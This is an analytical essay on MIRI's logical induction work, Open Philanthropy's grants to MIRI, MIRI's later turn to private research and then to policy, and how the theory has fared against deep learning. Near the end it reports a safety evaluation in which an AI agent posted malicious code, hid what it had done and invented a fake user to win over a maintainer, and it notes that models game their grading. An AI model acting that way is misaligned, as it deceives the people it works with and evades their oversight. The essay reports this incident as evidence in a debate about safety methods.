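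The same reasoning produces sensible odds for digits of pi. A trader has time to calculate the nth digit by day n, so Garrabrant and colleagues used digits much further out, at positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows too fast for a trader to calculate the digits in time. Suppose that "this digit is a 7" kept trading at 30 cents on the day each new digit came up. If no efficient method can predict the digits, about one in ten will be a 7. Someone who sells a share for 30 cents then pays out $1 about a tenth of the time, or 10 cents on average, and gains about 20 cents a share.

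To avoid unlimited risk, the seller keeps only a few bets open and waits for old ones to settle before making more. The wait may be very long, but the criterion has no deadline, so the profits would still grow without limit. The price therefore can't stay at 30 cents. It can't stay at 5 cents either, because a buyer could then profit in the same way, so the opening prices must approach 10 cents. Once the deductive process settles a digit, the price of that share moves to $1 or $0.

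### Building a market that no trader can beat

The main theorem is that a computer program can meet the demanding logical induction criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues built such a program from three parts.

The first is a budgeter, which takes a trader and a limit of b dollars and scales down any order that could push the trader's losses past the limit. It doesn't change the orders of a trader that would never have reached the limit.

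The second is a trading firm, which combines all the polynomial-time traders into one. A program can list them by pairing every program with every polynomial time limit and ignoring any that exceeds its limit. On day n, the firm uses the first n traders on the list. It runs each one with every whole-dollar budget and gives trader k with budget b a weight of 1/2^(k+b). These weights shrink so quickly that the firm can never lose more than $2. But each trader keeps a fixed share of the firm, so if any trader could exploit the market, the firm could too.

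The third part is a market maker, which sets each day's prices after examining what the firm would do at any prices it might choose. Since prices and trades depend on each other, the proof has to show that suitable prices exist. It does this by adjusting every price by the number of shares the firm would buy or sell at that price, raising it for buying and lowering it for selling, but keeping it between zero and $1. Because the firm's orders are continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some set of prices stays the same under this adjustment. At those prices the firm buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it cannot gain.

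The program can't always write down those prices exactly, so it searches through fractions until it finds prices at which the firm can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n. These gains add up to no more than $1 over all time, so the firm does not exploit the market, and therefore no trader on its list does either.

### What the criterion implies

Garrabrant and colleagues listed 17 features that they or earlier writers had wanted from reasoning under logical uncertainty. They designed the method to have two of them, being computable and being hard to exploit, and proved that ten more follow. They took this as evidence that the criterion captures part of what good reasoning is, much as the Dutch book argument supports probability theory by deriving many laws from one condition. The main results are:

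- Every price eventually settles, and the final prices obey the laws of probability. A sentence that the theory can neither prove nor disprove ends up strictly between 0 and 1.
- If a program can quickly write out a series of theorems, the price of the nth one on day n approaches $1, however long its proof is.
- If exactly one of three sentences is true in each case of a pattern, their prices come to add up to $1 before anyone can tell which one it is.
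- A sentence that amounts to "my price on day n will be below 80 cents" does not cause a contradiction. Its price approaches 80 cents, so closely that no trader can tell which side it will fall on.
- Roughly speaking, if a logical inductor learns that it will later give a claim a probability above 95%, it gives the claim at least about 95% now.

These results support Soares's earlier claim to Open Philanthropy that the two weaker papers in the 2016 review were steps towards one result. A logical inductor meets the definition in "Inductive Coherence" and also learns statistical patterns of the kind studied in the delays paper. The last property is also relevant to Vingean reflection. A logical inductor only has to expect its later judgements to be good, whereas Fallenstein and Kumar's system has to prove that its successor is reliable.

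### Limits of the result

Garrabrant and colleagues called their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It simulates an ever-growing number of traders and finds prices by brute force. Most of its guarantees describe what happens eventually, with poor bounds on how long that takes. They also proved that no program can calculate in general how long a logical inductor will need to become confident in a theorem, because one could use such a program to decide which sentences are provable, which is impossible.

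More strangely, someone could set every price to zero on the 23rd day and the market would still satisfy the criterion, because a finite number of terrible days doesn't affect whether an infinite sequence satisfies it. This is a serious gap for anyone hoping to rely on an AI system on a particular day.

The algorithm also makes no decisions, including about what to think about, so nobody can direct it to concentrate on Goldbach's conjecture, for example. And it isn't guaranteed to give sensible answers about what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. Soares and Fallenstein had argued that decision theory needs such answers. If an agent is a fixed program, it will take one particular action, and asking what would happen if it took another means reasoning about something logically impossible.

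Garrabrant and colleagues compared logical induction to Solomonoff induction, which is also useless as a practical program. They argued that Solomonoff induction's basic idea, consulting many experts, rewarding the accurate ones and penalising complexity, is now common in machine learning, and they hoped logical induction would supply a similar idea for reasoning about logical facts. But Dewey had already considered Solomonoff induction and judged that it had not proved applicable to real systems. A reader could accept every theorem in the paper and still share all of Dewey's doubts about HRAD. Garrabrant and colleagues suggested a practical test but left it for later work. It would take a narrow subject and a small set of fast traders, find approximate prices by standard methods, and check whether the program learned to respect logical patterns.

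### How the work was published

MIRI circulated a draft of an abridged version in August 2016 and put the full paper online on 12 September, according to MIRI's *Revisions*. The full paper runs to more than 120 pages, most of them proofs. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) is a shorter account that presents the criterion and its main consequences. TARK, a conference on the theory of rationality and knowledge, accepted it (*Accepted Papers*, 2017) and met in Liverpool from 24 to 26 July that year (Lang, *Proceedings Sixteenth Conference on Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge*, 2017).

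The conference was peer reviewed. According to the call for papers in ILLC's *News and Events*, submissions would be held to the usual standards of research publications, and authors had to explain what was new and why it mattered. But the programme committee had little more than five weeks, from 12 April to 20 May, by the dates in PlanetKR's *CFP TARK 2017*. The conference paper also leaves out the proofs and the construction for lack of space and refers readers to the full version. Its acceptance is good evidence that specialists thought the result new and worth presenting, but much weaker evidence that anybody checked the long proofs. The committee also had no reason to consider whether the result would make AI safer.

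### The grant of October 2017

Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) dates the new award to October 2017, a few months after Dewey's post. The award was for general support, so MIRI did not have to spend it on HRAD. Open Philanthropy described it as a renewal and increase that came sooner than expected.

| | Per year | Length | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant made in 2016 | $500,000 | One year | $500,000 |
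| Faster growth, declined in 2016 | About $1.5 million | Probably two years | About $3 million |
| Grant made in 2017 | $1.25 million | Three years | $3.75 million |

The 2017 grant gave MIRI 2.5 times as much per year as before. The yearly amount was close to what Open Philanthropy had turned down in 2016, and the total was larger.

MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* explains that Open Philanthropy set the figure of $1.25 million at half of MIRI's conservative estimate of what it could usefully spend each year from 2018 to 2020, which puts the estimate at $2.5 million. The increase depended on MIRI raising the other half elsewhere. Open Philanthropy usually avoided providing more than half of an organisation's money, so that the organisation would stay independent and not collapse if one funder left. It was open to giving more if MIRI could use the money well and find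 matching support.

The main new evidence was a "very positive review" of logical induction by an unnamed machine learning researcher. Open Philanthropy said the reviewer was interested in AI safety, was rated an outstanding researcher by at least one of its close advisors, and was generally regarded as outstanding in the field. It had previously found nobody who met these criteria to a similar degree and was similarly excited about MIRI's technical research. It called the review a significant update, though it would not generally make such a grant on that basis alone. The review added to Open Philanthropy's reasons from 2016, such as MIRI's thoughtfulness and distinctive perspective.

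The lesser reason concerned Open Philanthropy's other grants, not MIRI's research. In 2016 it had made few grants in this area and worried that a large one would look like a strong endorsement. By late 2017 it had made several more, so one large grant stood out less.

### How much one review could show

Open Philanthropy did not publish the review, which makes it harder to use than the reviews from 2016. When a reviewer found gaps in the delays paper, anyone could look up the lemma, and Taylor could answer. Here outsiders had only the reviewer's qualifications, which are reasons to trust the person's judgement but don't show what the person admired. The number of people Open Philanthropy had asked also matters. A funder that keeps showing a result to excellent researchers will probably find an enthusiast eventually, so that enthusiasm should persuade it less than enthusiasm from the first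 person it asks.

Open Philanthropy presented the review mainly as evidence of technical quality. It was still sceptical of the research's value after weighing its advisors' opinions and arguments. But it now saw a "much more robust" case that MIRI's research had a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable, considering how different it was from other safety work.

This is compatible with Dewey's 10%, which assumed that HRAD would reach maturity. Evidence of technical quality is relevant to whether MIRI could get it there. Suppose, for illustration, that the review raised the chance of MIRI succeeding from 5% to 10%. With Dewey's 10% unchanged, the chance of the work significantly helping would double, from 0.5% to 1%.

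The review also weakens Dewey's argument that HRAD had few strong advocates among AI researchers, but this can't change his estimate much. If the shortage of advocates accounts only for the drop from 25% to 20% in his figures, removing it and raising the final 10% in proportion gives 12.5%. The theorem was not new to him either, since the paper had been public for months when he wrote his post.

The grant departs more clearly from Dewey's ambivalence about paying for MIRI to grow. MIRI had been spending about $2 million a year in 2016, and Open Philanthropy was now planning to cover half of a $2.5 million budget and was willing to consider giving more. In explaining the grant, it did not address his point that HRAD was poorly suited to bringing in more researchers. One distinguished reader's interest is only a start on that problem.

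Still, Open Philanthropy did not need to change its mind much, because the new yearly figure was within the range it had called defensible in 2016. Once the worry about signalling had faded, a moderately better opinion of MIRI's technical work could justify moving towards the top of that range, provided other donors were also willing to fund the growth.

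## What the years since 2017 have shown

### Funding after 2017

In February 2019, before MIRI's three-year grant ran out, Open Philanthropy recommended a second grant. A top-up that November brought it to $2,652,500 over two years. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* explains that Open Philanthropy saw the pros and cons of supporting MIRI much as before, but had handed the decision about the amount to a Committee for Effective Altruism Support.

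The committee consisted of Open Philanthropy staff and trusted outside advisors. They read material the grantees submitted, met to discuss it, and each voted on how to divide a fixed budget among several organisations. The average of the votes set each grant. According to Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*, the funder tried this partly because it was not giving these grantees as much oversight and vetting as it wanted. It also warned that other donors sometimes thought its investigations went deeper than they really did.

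In February 2020 the committee's votes led to a much larger grant, $7,703,750 over two years, and Open Philanthropy again said that it saw the pros and cons much as before. MIRI (2020) calculated that, with what remained of the 2019 grant, it would receive $4.38 million a year, or roughly 60% of its expected budget for 2020 and 2021. The yearly amount was three and a half times that of the 2017 grant, and the share of the budget was above the 50% limit that Open Philanthropy had usually tried to keep to.

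Open Philanthropy's four general grants to MIRI from 2016 to 2020 totaled about $14.6 million. They may not reflect growing confidence in MIRI's research, because Open Philanthropy did not report a new expert review with either of the later grants, or any change of mind about HRAD. A committee member might have voted for MIRI because of its theorems, its early warnings about AI or its need for money, and an average of votes doesn't show which of these reasons mattered.

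The 2020 grant covered two years, and Open Philanthropy closed the committee in February 2022. In June 2026, MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* reported a $10 million gift from Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation had funded the earlier grants. By then, technical research was no longer MIRI's main work.

### Research in private

Thirteen months after the 2017 grant, MIRI announced that it would stop publishing most of its results. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), published under Soares's name, called the policy "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit.

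Much of the private work belonged to a programme that MIRI started in 2017 alongside Agent Foundations. The programme's researchers wrote software to test their ideas and looked for an alternative to gradient descent, the method of repeated small corrections by which neural networks learn. They wanted a method that was just as widely applicable, but whose workings people could understand and direct from the start. Soares considered this work continuous with the older agenda, and wrote that people who weren't excited by logical inductors probably wouldn't be excited by the new work either.

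MIRI kept research private partly because explaining half-finished ideas took time away from having better ones, and partly because a real insight into how minds work might help other people build more powerful AI. Soares thought MIRI should publish its results widely if they were like interval arithmetic, which gives an upper and a lower limit for each calculation so that its user knows how large the error could be, but doesn't make computers any faster. But publishing might do harm if the results were like probability theory, which was central to how people discovered modern machine learning. Soares thought it was very hard to tell in advance which kind a result would be.

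Soares admitted that under the policy MIRI would get less feedback from outside scientists, and donors would find it harder to know whether the work deserved their money. He thought MIRI could now accept these drawbacks, partly because funding was less of a constraint than before. Open Philanthropy's grant therefore probably made it easier for MIRI to stop showing its work to outsiders.

In the same update, Soares mentioned that he had stumbled across a solution to the original version of the "tiling agents" problem, which concerns how an agent can trust the successors it builds. He said a paper would be out "soon. Or, at least, eventually." Until then, outsiders had no proof to check.

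Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, Soares wrote that the programme had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He did not know whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. People outside MIRI had seen almost none of the work, so they were much less able to judge the cause.

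His admission is believable because organisations rarely volunteer that their main project has failed. It doesn't cover Agent Foundations, which had continued in parallel. Outsiders couldn't have judged MIRI by the papers it still published, since MIRI warned that these were unrepresentative of its research as a whole. The 2016 reviewers had also worked from an odd sample, but Open Philanthropy at least knew how it had chosen those papers.

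MIRI had expected privacy to speed up its research. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (Demski, 2024), Abram Demski, who worked on the Agent Foundations team, wrote that he had come to think privacy slowed research down significantly, because private research lacks the feedback that public research gets. He acknowledged that some people at MIRI still disagreed with him.

### MIRI gives up agent foundations

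According to MIRI (2025), technical research was its main focus until about 2022. It then turned to warning people about the race to build superintelligent AI. By mid-2024 it was trying to convince policymakers and the public that frontier AI development urgently needed to be shut down.

In its June 2024 newsletter, MIRI announced that the Agent Foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month. Demski wrote that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. Soares and Yudkowsky had set it up, but as AI advanced they increasingly doubted that its work would produce significant results in time. MIRI's leaders considered changing the team's focus or hosting it as an independent group with its own funding, but decided against both.

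MIRI still praised the team's research. One employee, giving a personal opinion in the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, called the team a "slam dunk at the time" and said many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency. MIRI's stated reason for the split was timing, so the split is weak evidence about the quality of the theorems and stronger evidence about their usefulness, which Dewey had doubted.

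In 2026 MIRI's work included AI StopWatch, a running commentary on AI news. According to MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), the service covers jobs and privacy as well as extinction because MIRI hopes readers will become more interested in its view of the long-term risks. MIRI had also promoted a documentary film, *The AI Doc*.

Some of the former team now work together again elsewhere. In 2026, Demski, Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat joined Gillen and Kaarel Hänni at Resolution, a new nonprofit for alignment research, as Gillen announced in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*. They intend to continue in the spirit of the MIRI team, with projects on what concepts are, when one agent can trust another, and better foundations for game theory.

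Resolution's only initial funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Of the $160 million, $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing Resolution needs. The two organisations went from first conversation to confirmed grant in six weeks. The funder that was unimpressed by most of MIRI's papers in 2016 now supports an organisation that employs an author of two of them. The grant is at most a weak endorsement of agent foundations, because it pays for a wide range of research and the announcement doesn't mention agent foundations.

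### Has the theory helped with a real system?

Dewey had written that attempts to use HRAD to understand, fix or design real AI systems were most likely to make him more optimistic. In 2018 Soares readily agreed that machine learning researchers weren't using logical induction, and added that "they're not supposed to". He was excited that somebody could now write down a theory of how to give sensible probabilities to mathematical facts, which nobody could do a few years earlier. He counted this as deconfusion, but conceded that, for the moment, people had to recognise deconfusion mostly through abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations of what the new understanding made possible.

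By 2026 there was still little sign of practical use. When Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, and his colleagues launched Resolution, they surveyed the field and wrote that no existing nonprofit working on alignment theory had yet affected how deep learning works at the largest scale. This gap helps justify their new organisation, but they are also enthusiastic about theory and have little reason to understate its achievements. Their statement does not rule out smaller successes, such as using a theory to explain one program's mistakes. But Gillen also described the practical benefit as still to come. He argued that engineers in most fields can reason precisely about situations they have never seen, and that agent foundations is an attempt to make that possible for AI.

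The theoretical work has continued. In 2020, MIRI highlighted two frameworks. Garrabrant's "Cartesian frames" describe agents without assuming a fixed boundary between the agent and its surroundings. "Infra-Bayesianism", by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, deals with a reasoner whose list of possible worlds may not include the real one. Demski's essay "Radical Probabilism" explained what he saw as an important shift in perspective behind logical induction. Kosoy, whose draft on optimal predictors had divided Open Philanthropy's readers in 2016, also published a revised paper on optimal estimators with Appel in the *Journal of Applied Logics*. Gillen's team lists logical induction among the results it wants to build on, and its work on concepts will start from a more recent theory called Condensation. However, many of the people continuing this research are the ones who started it, and academic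 publication isn't the use that Dewey asked about.

Deep learning has since produced systems that can do research mathematics. Resolution cites the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A system that works on such problems has to deal with facts it can't yet prove, which is the subject of logical induction, but its builders did not need a finished theory of logical uncertainty.

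This would not have surprised MIRI. Soares wrote in 2018 that people could reach general AI by trial and error without understanding what they were building, much as evolution produced human intelligence. He thought the danger came from this lack of understanding. The success of deep learning therefore does little to undermine MIRI's fears, though it gives more reason to doubt its remedy. Open Philanthropy's technical advisors had thought HRAD especially unlikely to help if transformative AI came from deep learning within 20 years. Halfway through that period, the most advanced systems are built with deep learning. Soares had accepted that if deep learning was already close to general AI, most of the value of MIRI's work would have to come from applying it directly to deep learning systems.

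### Advocates among AI researchers

The shortage of strong advocates is a little less clear than it was in 2017. Irving, who has worked at OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain and helped establish the standard method of training language models on human judgements, is the sort of mainstream researcher whose interest Dewey looked for. He and his colleagues are excited about agent foundations, among other areas, and expect that some of its deep ideas could improve methods for existing language models.

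But agent foundations is one item under "game theory" in a long list that also includes learning theory and ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Irving and his colleagues hope for useful pieces, which Dewey already thought plausible. They don't argue that safe AI requires a complete account of reasoning. Gillen wrote that by joining he did not mean to endorse everything else at Resolution.

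Soares and Yudkowsky, who had been HRAD's most prominent advocates, no longer expect answers to its questions soon enough to matter, though they have not said that the questions were the wrong ones. Gillen, who is still working on those questions, thinks the work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and gives higher priority to delaying superintelligence.

### Learning from people

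Dewey's preferred alternative was learning to reason from humans, and a closely related method is now widely used. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give answers that score well. Christiano, whose writing Dewey had relied on, was one of RLHF's main inventors.

Christiano no longer sounds like someone whose approach has worked. In September 2026, Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reported that he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term and was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team to reduce it. Semafor said he had long believed that AI would develop gradually and be made safe. Two months later, at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he said he saw a high risk of AI taking over within three years.

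Field (2026) reported the speech for Forbes Australia in *'Sock puppets'*. In her paraphrase, training rewards a model for a high score, which is different from teaching it to help people, and models are learning to game the grading. Christiano's example came from a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, in which an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on GitHub to complete a task. When the code's human maintainer became an obstacle, the agent hid what it had done and created a false second user to argue that the request was reasonable.

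An agent that invents a supporter to win over a maintainer seems to understand people's objections well enough, but it uses that understanding to get around them. This casts some doubt on the argument, which Dewey had borrowed from Christiano, that even a vague understanding of people would be enough to get a system started safely.

RLHF is still only a partial test of Dewey's idea, which was for humans to approve of the reasoning itself. Rating finished answers is much cruder, and a model can earn a good rating for reasoning that nobody would endorse. The incident also fits his expectation that some problems would show up early, in weaker systems.

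### If the alternative fails

Christiano's warning does not show that MIRI's research would have worked, since both approaches could fail. HRAD researchers would still have needed to produce a mature theory, and engineers would have needed a way to apply it to the systems that companies build.

Dewey put the chance that mature HRAD would significantly help at about 10%, and his estimate would go back up to about 20% if all other alignment work turned out to be worthless. But the 20% rested on a 25% chance that HRAD would apply to advanced AI at all, and much of his hope for that came from the possibility that advanced AI would look unlike the AI of 2017. If, for illustration, the success of deep learning cut the 25% to 10% and the rest of his reasoning stayed the same, HRAD's chance of significantly helping would fall to 8%. That is below his original 10%, even on the assumption that all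 other alignment work is worthless.

MIRI had always expected methods like Christiano's to fail, so the warning counts in its favour on that point. Yet MIRI responded to the lack of a good alternative by letting its agent foundations team go, rather than putting more money into the research, and it began asking governments to stop the AI race.
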